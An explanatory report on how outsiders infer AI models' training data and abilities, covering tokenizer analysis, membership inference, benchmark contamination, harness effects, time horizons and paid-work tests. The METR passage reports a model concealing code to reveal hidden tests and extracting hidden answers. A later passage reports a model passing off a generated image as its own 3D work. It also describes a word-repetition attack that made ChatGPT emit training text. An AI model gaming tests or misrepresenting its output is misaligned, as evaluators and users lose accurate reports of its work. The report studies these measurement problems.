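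The competition and security arguments for secrecy are much stronger for a full recipe than for a few totals. Meta and Alibaba have published the token counts of leading models without any obvious harm. An attacker can't use a count to work out which pages to poison, and a rival can't use it to reproduce a filtering method. But it would reveal how close the developer is to running out of text, which investors and competitors would like to know.

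### Reconstructing the data from outside

Researchers have tried to infer what developers won't disclose, partly from tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. Many companies publish their tokenizers. The usual kind starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were most common in the text the tokenizer was trained on.

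In 2024 Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used the order of a tokenizer's merges to estimate the mixture of languages and computer code in its training text. Suppose the text contains only English and code. One pair of letters occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 5 times in code, while another occurs 10 times in English and 20 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the first pair before the second, English must have made up at least 43% of the text. Thousands of merges each add such a condition, and together they narrow the estimate to a small range. Hayase's team estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English.

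This method measures proportions precisely, but it doesn't measure totals. A mixture that is 39% non-English could contain a billion tokens or 50 trillion. Developers can also train the tokenizer on a different sample from the one they use to train the model.

Membership inference means testing whether a particular document was in a model's training data. A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so the simplest test compares its loss on the document and on similar text. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on models with public training data and found that most were barely better than guessing. Large models are trained on most documents only once or a few times, which leaves little trace. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models to make the test stronger, but in realistic conditions the stronger test still ranked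 a training document above one not used in training less than 70% of the time.

A reliable test of whether a model was trained on a given document would solve much of the problem. Researchers could run it on a random sample of the world's usable text, find that the model was trained on 30% of the sample, and conclude that D was about 30 trillion distinct tokens. With a weak test, a small mistake about its error rate can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the test flags 60% of the documents in the training corpus and is thought to flag 40% of the others. If it really flags 45% of the others, the same calculation gives 48 trillion tokens when the true figure is 30 trillion.

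Extraction gives more definite evidence, because a model that reproduces a long passage word for word was very likely trained on it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began producing other text, including passages from its training data, and the team recovered more than 10,000 of these passages for about $200. But models mostly memorize text that appears many times in the training data, so extracted passages are a poor sample of that data, and a document that can't be extracted may still have been included.

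### Inferring compute from scores

Other methods start from models' performance. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of about 100 existing models instead of new training runs. They found that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences in scores, and that within a family of models these abilities grow with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability.

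For a closed model, a score reflects the combined effect of compute and efficiency, so an outsider needs to know one to calculate the other. The 2025 scale by Ho and colleagues can place a closed model without a figure for its compute, but it can't separate the contributions of compute and efficiency.

Outsiders therefore estimate the compute separately. Epoch AI does this from the number of parameters and tokens if a developer has published them, or from the number of chips and the length of training. If neither is available, it estimates how much compute the model used from how much comparable models needed to reach the same benchmark scores. This method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute was known, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, when the true number was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

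Estimates made this way can't be used to measure how efficient a model is. Epoch AI inferred the compute of some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their scores by assuming that each model was about as efficient as others of its time. Dividing a model's performance by that compute returns the same assumption. This problem affects any study of algorithmic progress that uses such estimates.

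Even a good estimate of a model's training compute leaves the amount of training text very uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That implies 6 to 13 trillion tokens if the model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 19 to 42 trillion at Llama 3's ratio of 214. These figures also don't show how much of the text was new, repeated or synthetic.

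GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows that a model's performance can be a misleading guide to how much compute it used. Each earlier generation of GPT used around 100 times as much compute as the previous one. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, it would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Anyone who assumed that better scores meant more compute would also have expected GPT-5 to use more than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

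Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely did use less, though the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance, a large gain in efficiency that had looked from outside like ordinary growth in scale.

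But data may have played a part in that decision too. Epoch AI argues that scaling post-training further would have needed either more experiments than OpenAI had the time and compute for, or post-training data that it didn't have. If data was the constraint, the shortage was of good tasks and examples rather than web pages. We also can't tell from the lower compute how much text GPT-5 was trained on, because a smaller model can be trained on more text with the same compute.

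### Contamination

All these estimates depend on test scores. If a model's training data contain the test questions or their answers, its score partly measures memory. This is called contamination, and the resulting gain in score can look exactly like the gain from a better method.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems on a benchmark and has memorized the answers to a random tenth of them. It will score 64%. If we placed it on the scale of Ho and colleagues using this benchmark alone, with the standard slope of 1, the extra four points would look like the result of using 2.75 times as much compute. That is about a year of algorithmic progress by the 2024 estimate, even though the model has gained no skill. Combining many benchmarks reduces the error unless developers have seen most of them.

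A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each comes from a bug report in a public Python project. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. Later versions of the projects, which contain the correct repairs, are also public, and AI developers commonly train on such code.

Between roughly August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. A plateau like this could suggest that models were approaching a limit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, such as tests that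 required a specific function name not given in the problem.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If an honest solver failed all of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the record. The plateau therefore says very little about any limit on the models. (The audit covered the problems models found hardest, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362.)

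A model can score above such a ceiling by using what it remembers from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that this setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which it could have learned from the release notes. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the total improvement over the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, so the 6.2% doesn't measure how much contamination raised the score.

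OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, spending up to 15 turns on each to try to get them to reveal what they remembered. All three reproduced some repairs or details of problem descriptions. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how many of their correct answers depended on having seen it, because a model that remembers a repair might have been able to work it out anyway.

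Replacing the benchmark didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but it later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Private tests written by experts are harder to contaminate, but they are secret, like the training data, so outsiders have to trust the people who wrote and graded them.

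### What fully open models can show

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork with fully open models. The best-known series is Olmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the institute published the parameters, the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the models.

When a model's training corpus is public, researchers can search it for test questions and compare the model's scores on problems it has seen with its scores on new ones. They can count how often a fact appears and check the prediction by Kalai and colleagues about facts that appear only once. When studying reward training, they can check whether a supposedly new strategy already appeared in the text the model read beforehand. They can also test membership inference and other methods of outside inference on a model where they know the right answer.

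An open recipe lets researchers measure *a* directly. They could train the same model on the full corpus and on half of it, then repeat both runs with a different method and compare the losses. The main obstacle is cost. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on Olmo 3's roughly 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip running at a typical 40% of its maximum speed, a single run would cost about $350,000.

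The results are less certain to apply to the largest closed models. The biggest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, so its initial training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 1/400 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that some methods become more valuable with scale, while Qin's experiments suggest that repeating text becomes less valuable. A measurement of *a* on Olmo 3 could therefore be too high or too low for a model trained with 400 times as much computation.

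Closed developers also have material that an open project can't publish, including licensed archives, customers' conversations and tasks written by paid experts. A model may learn much more per token from some of this material than from the public web. When an open corpus includes text written by a closed model, researchers can read that text, but they can't find out how much human writing the model needed to produce it.

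## Judging how advanced a system is by what it does in use

When a developer hides its data and methods, outsiders can still give its system tasks and examine the results. If the system completes a task that is new to it, it can do at least that much, whatever went into its training. Results can also disprove a claimed limit, such as that no model trained on text can do a certain task, even if nobody outside the company knows how many tokens the training used.

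However, success in use depends on the whole system, not just the model. To repair a program or fill in a spreadsheet, a language model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. People often help too, by framing the problem, correcting the system partway through or picking the best of several results.

A failure shows much less than a success does. The system may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of money or time, lacked a tool or refused the task. The test may also be faulty, as many of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified were. Even if a system fails 20 attempts in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and another harness might raise it further.

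For a fair reading, four conditions should hold:

- The tasks are new to the model, so that contamination can't raise the score.
- The tester reports the budget, including the number of attempts, since enough attempts make even a rare success likely.
- The tester reports all human help.
- Comparisons between models use the same harness.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve every game, and a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, set the human standard with about 500 members of the public.

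In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that runs the model on the benchmark's games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games, it kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

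OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later reported a similar effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives results for OpenAI's next flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and summarizing long sessions.

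| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its parameters and training data were the same in both harnesses, so the extra 37 points can't have come from more text. Anyone who saw only the Standard scores would have underestimated what the existing model could do.

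The harness doesn't fully explain Astra's score, because Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, although on a different set of games. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter score is the better lower bound on what Astra can do when its developer sets it up.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated next to Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise over Sol, but on a narrow kind of task. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra can match people in general.

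Averaging many benchmarks reduces the influence of any single test, but someone still has to choose which ones to include. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes such an average. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give version 4.1.1 scores of 61.2 for Astra and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the results Artificial Analysis (2026) published on September 9, the two models tied at 53. Fable's 4.5-point lead disappeared within days, most likely because the company had revised its index.

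### Time horizons and cheating

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures how long a task can be before a system starts to fail. Its staff pay skilled people to do over a hundred software tasks and time them. They then run the AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

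p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where s is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If s is 1, a system with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds on 80% of attempts at three-hour tasks.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty in human working time, and doesn't mean that the system works alone for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the people METR timed knew little about the project beforehand, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that person's work. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and METR found that systems do worse on messier tasks.

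A horizon also depends on which tasks are in the collection. When METR (2026) switched to a larger collection, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how the testers scored cheating, meaning attempts that exploit a fault in the test or break the rules of the task (METR, 2026). In one case, Sol concealed code in a trial submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness.

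| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

Each way of scoring exploits has a drawback. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which would show where the model begins to fail, so the interval stretches to more than five working years. Counting them as failures ignores the chance that Sol could have solved some of those tasks without the exploit. A tester could check this by closing the loophole and running the task again.

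METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, and it treats all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The highest lower bound one can safely take from the table is about 5 hours, the bottom of the first interval. The hardest part of METR's judgment was whether Sol was far ahead of other leading models. METR had to look beyond its own test for this, and it concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead.

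The evaluation also relied on cooperation from OpenAI, which gave METR access to the model's private reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement and had to approve the published report. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests made from paid work

Another way to get closer to real use is to test systems on work that somebody would pay for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind from OpenAI, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the system's work with a professional's, without being told which is which.

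The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had sold, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and music. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Human judges decide whether a client would find the system's version at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

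| Test | Best score at launch | Best score, February 2026 | Latest published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins and ties | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), and the 84.9% on GDPval comes from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 automated only 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Both tests are meant to measure paid work, so quoting only one can make the model look nearly equal to professionals or nearly useless. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, where models are weaker.

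The GDPval percentages also need some care because they count ties in the model's favour. If two workers are equally good and the judges call 14% of comparisons a tie, each worker wins 43% and scores 57% for wins and ties together. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was below parity. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and lost 26%, which puts it clearly above parity. But the judges' preferences are noisy, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also admit that experts could sometimes recognize a model by its style, such as OpenAI models' frequent use of long dashes.

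Neither test includes much of what makes office work hard. The instructions contain everything the worker needs, nobody changes their mind halfway, and the work is delivered only once. A third test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, APEX-Agents, puts the relevant files among irrelevant ones and unfinished projects, as in a real office. Its tasks from banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. The tasks were chosen because models find them hard, which also lowers the score. Brand and Burnham expect systems to become more useful as they progress on all three tests, but more for delegating separate tasks than for replacing whole jobs.

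Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen because both the models and the test conditions improved. Brand and Burnham report that the first runs had a one-hour time limit and lacked much of the relevant software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes current runs of up to 24 hours, with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that critiques each draft until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Better conditions can't account for the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 had many of these improvements and still scored only 4%.

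Sources also differ on Fable 5's score. The Decoder reports 16.1%, based on the 218 of 240 projects that judges could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. That is 35 successes, or 14.6% if the model had failed all the missing projects. The center's figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the center may have assessed the remaining projects later. All three figures are well above the 8.3% of the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8.

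### When the judge is also a model

Human judging is slow and expensive, so developers and testers want to automate it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the system's work. The center adjusted the judge until it agreed with people on four older models, which had passed 3.3% of the time, and then applied it to two newer models.

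| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still put the models in roughly the right order, but it exaggerated the improvement. By its scores, the newer models were about six times as successful as the older ones, when the true figure was about two to two and a half times. The judge's error distorted the trend because it grew with the models' ability, probably because better models make work that looks finished but has faults that are harder to find. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator rather than from its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.

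Similar trouble affects independent versions of GDPval. Artificial Analysis runs the public tasks with one harness for all models and has a model compare the results in pairs. It turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points higher wins a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of comparisons. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 1866. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, with a margin of error of about 26 points each, so the order of these three means little. The leader's 266 points over the reference model imply that it would win about 82% of their comparisons. A rating of this kind shows how models compare with one another, not how they compare with a professional.

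### Who deserves credit for a discovery

Scientific discoveries seem to be better evidence than tests, because an answer that nobody knew can't have been put into the training data. But it is hard to work out what the people involved contributed.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the discovery was a joint result, and Claude's share could be anything from a decisive idea to a summary of what the group already suspected. One could narrow this down by giving the group's findings, as they stood before Claude saw them, to another model and to biologists working without AI.

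Computer-checked mathematics leaves less room for dispute. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI about those proofs. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A correct proof also doesn't show how much the model cost to run or who chose the problem. We can't calculate a success rate from the 722 manuscripts without knowing how many problems the model tried.

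### Abilities that stay out of sight

Those manuscripts also show why public products are a poor guide to what a company can do. Until October 6, an outsider judging OpenAI by its released models would have missed whatever the unreleased one did better. The delay matters most to people trying to spot a plateau, because a period without new releases could mean that progress has stopped or that a company is holding back its newest model.

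Released models may also refuse tasks they are able to do. Astra will not write working attacks on software vulnerabilities for ordinary users, so a public test would show almost none of its ability to do so. OpenAI tested it without the usual safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into attacks, and it scored 100%. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in the training data, OpenAI made a newer set from vulnerabilities discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that set, compared with 5.5% for Sol. Astra's score may have dropped partly because it could no longer rely on memory and partly because the problems were harder, but the newer score is the safer lower bound on its ability.

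A model can also perform below its ability because it does less work. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on its version of GDPval, which means it would win about 44% of comparisons against the older model, although it scored 59% to Sol's 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work on a computer. Astra took an average of 24 turns per GDPval task, while Sol took 45 and Fable 5.1 took 60. It may have stopped too early, in which case a harness that made it check its work could recover the loss. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a general prompt to inspect its documents before delivering them and some changes to the harness.

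### Productivity, adoption and revenue

Field studies measure people at work, including the unclear requests, old software and checking that tests leave out. These studies need a comparison group, because people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on a random half of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models of that time are long out of date, so the 19% figure no longer applies, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

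Later evidence on programming shows that AI increases coding activity much more than it increases the output of finished software. In work that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code is a share w of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to

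(1 − w) + w/2.8

of what it was. With w = 0.36, this is 0.77, which allows 30% more releases. Deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved would make up the other 64%. This is only one possible explanation, since some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed. In either case, the 30% is a poor measure of how well the model writes code, and the 180% is a poor measure of what users gain.

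Adoption is an even less direct measure of ability. Patwardhan and colleagues call it a lagging indicator, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread after they worked. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Slow purchasing, training and reorganization explain the flat profit figure better than a stall in the technology does, because the models improved a great deal over that year on every paid-work test above.

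Revenue is harder to fake than a benchmark score, because customers who pay month after month presumably find the product useful. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing, competition and the number of chips a company can get. A good sales team can raise it without any improvement in the model, and it can fall after a price cut even while the model is getting better.

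Studies of many separate tasks are a useful middle ground between a single test and the whole economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. They found that ability mostly rises continuously across many tasks, with little sign of sudden leaps in a few. A sudden leap on one benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, is therefore weak evidence of an equally sudden leap in usefulness.

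The Remote Labor Index gives a reason not to measure all this work on one scale. A time horizon is meaningful for software because tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in freelance work. Models took minutes to finish some illustrations and programs that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music that a skilled musician can write down quickly.

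### From performance back to data

Observing a system in use gives a lower bound on what it can do, and repeating the same tests over time shows a trend. Inferring anything about the training data from either is much harder.

Keeping the harness fixed at least separates the model's effect on the score from the harness's. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose by 55 percentage points from Sol to Astra, and that gain must come from the model. OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't say how much each contributed. More text, better text, more practice on games or a larger network could each have produced the same score.

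A model's efficiency in use doesn't show how much it learned from its data. When Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, it used about a third as many output tokens per task and cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63. A model may write less because it is larger and needs fewer steps, because its training rewarded short answers, or because it learned more from its data. The number of tokens in a model's answers also has no fixed relation to the number it was trained on.

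Rising performance can't show that data has stopped being a constraint, but it is evidence against the claim that the limit has already arrived. A plateau would be harder to interpret, because refusals, a poor harness, a faulty test or an unreleased successor could all produce one while models could still learn plenty from the data. To find out whether more text or a better method produced the 55 points, someone would have to train Astra again on Sol's corpus, and only OpenAI has both the model and the corpus.

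## What comparisons over time and across subjects show

Outsiders can also look for a data limit indirectly, by comparing published results. If a shortage of text were holding AI systems back, progress should slow as developers use up the available text, and systems should do worst in subjects where people have recorded the least. Other causes can produce the same patterns, so each comparison needs checking against them.

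### What a shortage would do to the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can still measure progress after individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and a ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

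The 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a shortage of text would slow the index. In their units, fivefold growth in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to capability each year, and better methods add 0.297. If text ran out and extra training compute became useless, progress would slow by about half. The slowdown could be smaller, since larger models would still learn more from the same text, or larger, since some of what counts as better methods is really better text.

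So far, progress has sped up. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 162 in June 2026. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The best models without this training had gained 6 points a year.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, tests that trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives its score as 166, and another edition of the index gives 167. The trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicts 165 for that date, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. If the pace of progress had halved a year earlier, the best model would have scored around 158. A slowdown that began in the spring of 2026 could still fall within the margin of error,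 because six months at half speed would lower the score by only 3.5 points.

Newer scores are harder to compare with these because the index's statistics changed in November 2026, as described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). By then Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when doing the institute's own work, so a record score on the index doesn't show that a model can do a job.

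This evidence counts strongly against claims, such as Musk's, that a shortage of data had already stopped progress by 2025. It doesn't count against the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, which has the text running out around 2028. Both they and their critics would expect an index to keep rising in 2026.

A flat stretch wouldn't have proved a shortage of data either. The best score hardly moved for nearly a year while GPT-4 held the record, even though developers had plenty of unused text. Claude 3 Opus then took the record in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. Epoch AI notes that no model since GPT-4 has led for as long, and that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

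### Where the gains came from

For models with published training details, we can check whether higher scores came with more training text. The token counts below are from the list of datasets discussed earlier, and the scores are from Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Released | Trillions of tokens | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 122.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 129.1 |
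| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 140.6 |

Kimi K2 scored 18 points more than Llama 3 after training on almost the same number of tokens, so almost none of the difference comes from the amount of text. At the recent rate of progress, a gain of 18 points takes over a year. Kimi K2 also took about half the compute to train, because it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token.

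The actual cause of the difference is less clear. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, used a better network design, better filtering, rewritten text and more training after the initial stage. Some of the difference may not be real progress. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimize for benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. But this seems unlikely to explain all 18 points.

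The effect of training with rewards is easier to isolate, because several developers have released two versions of a model with the same initial training on text.

| Ordinary version | Score | Reasoning version | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 5.5 |
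| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 1.0 |

In three of the four pairs, the gain equals about five months of progress at the recent rate, with almost no new web text. The gain comes from both the extra training and the much longer answers that reasoning models write, and their effects can't be separated using the table. The pairs are also consistent with the timing of the overall acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated that acceleration to April 2024 and connected it with reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

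However, a developer can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model only once. Progress has continued at 14 points a year for about two years, so something must have kept adding to that first gain. One candidate is the compute used to run models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Another candidate is purchased data, since developers now pay outside suppliers billions of dollars a year for tasks, examples and expert judgments.

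If much of the recent progress comes from purchased data, data is still a constraint, but developers overcome it by buying more. The rising index is as consistent with that explanation as with the view that data hardly matters.

### Research mathematics

Scores have risen faster on FrontierMath Tier 4 than on any other hard test of knowledge and reasoning. The test began as 50 unpublished research-level problems that, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, can take experts weeks to solve.

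| Date | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

The first score comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. The Fable 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI reported the last score, which was 97.6% before rounding.

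Part of the jump between March and June comes from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI's changelog lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems. If it could get no credit on the 19 faulty ones, it had solved about 60% of the sound ones, so the corrections could account for about 20 of the 50 points gained by June. The same adjustment would raise the starting score to only about 10%, which leaves a rise of nearly 90 points in 14 months.

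OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring, along with their solutions, so an obvious concern is that answers leaked. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, although the difference isn't statistically significant.

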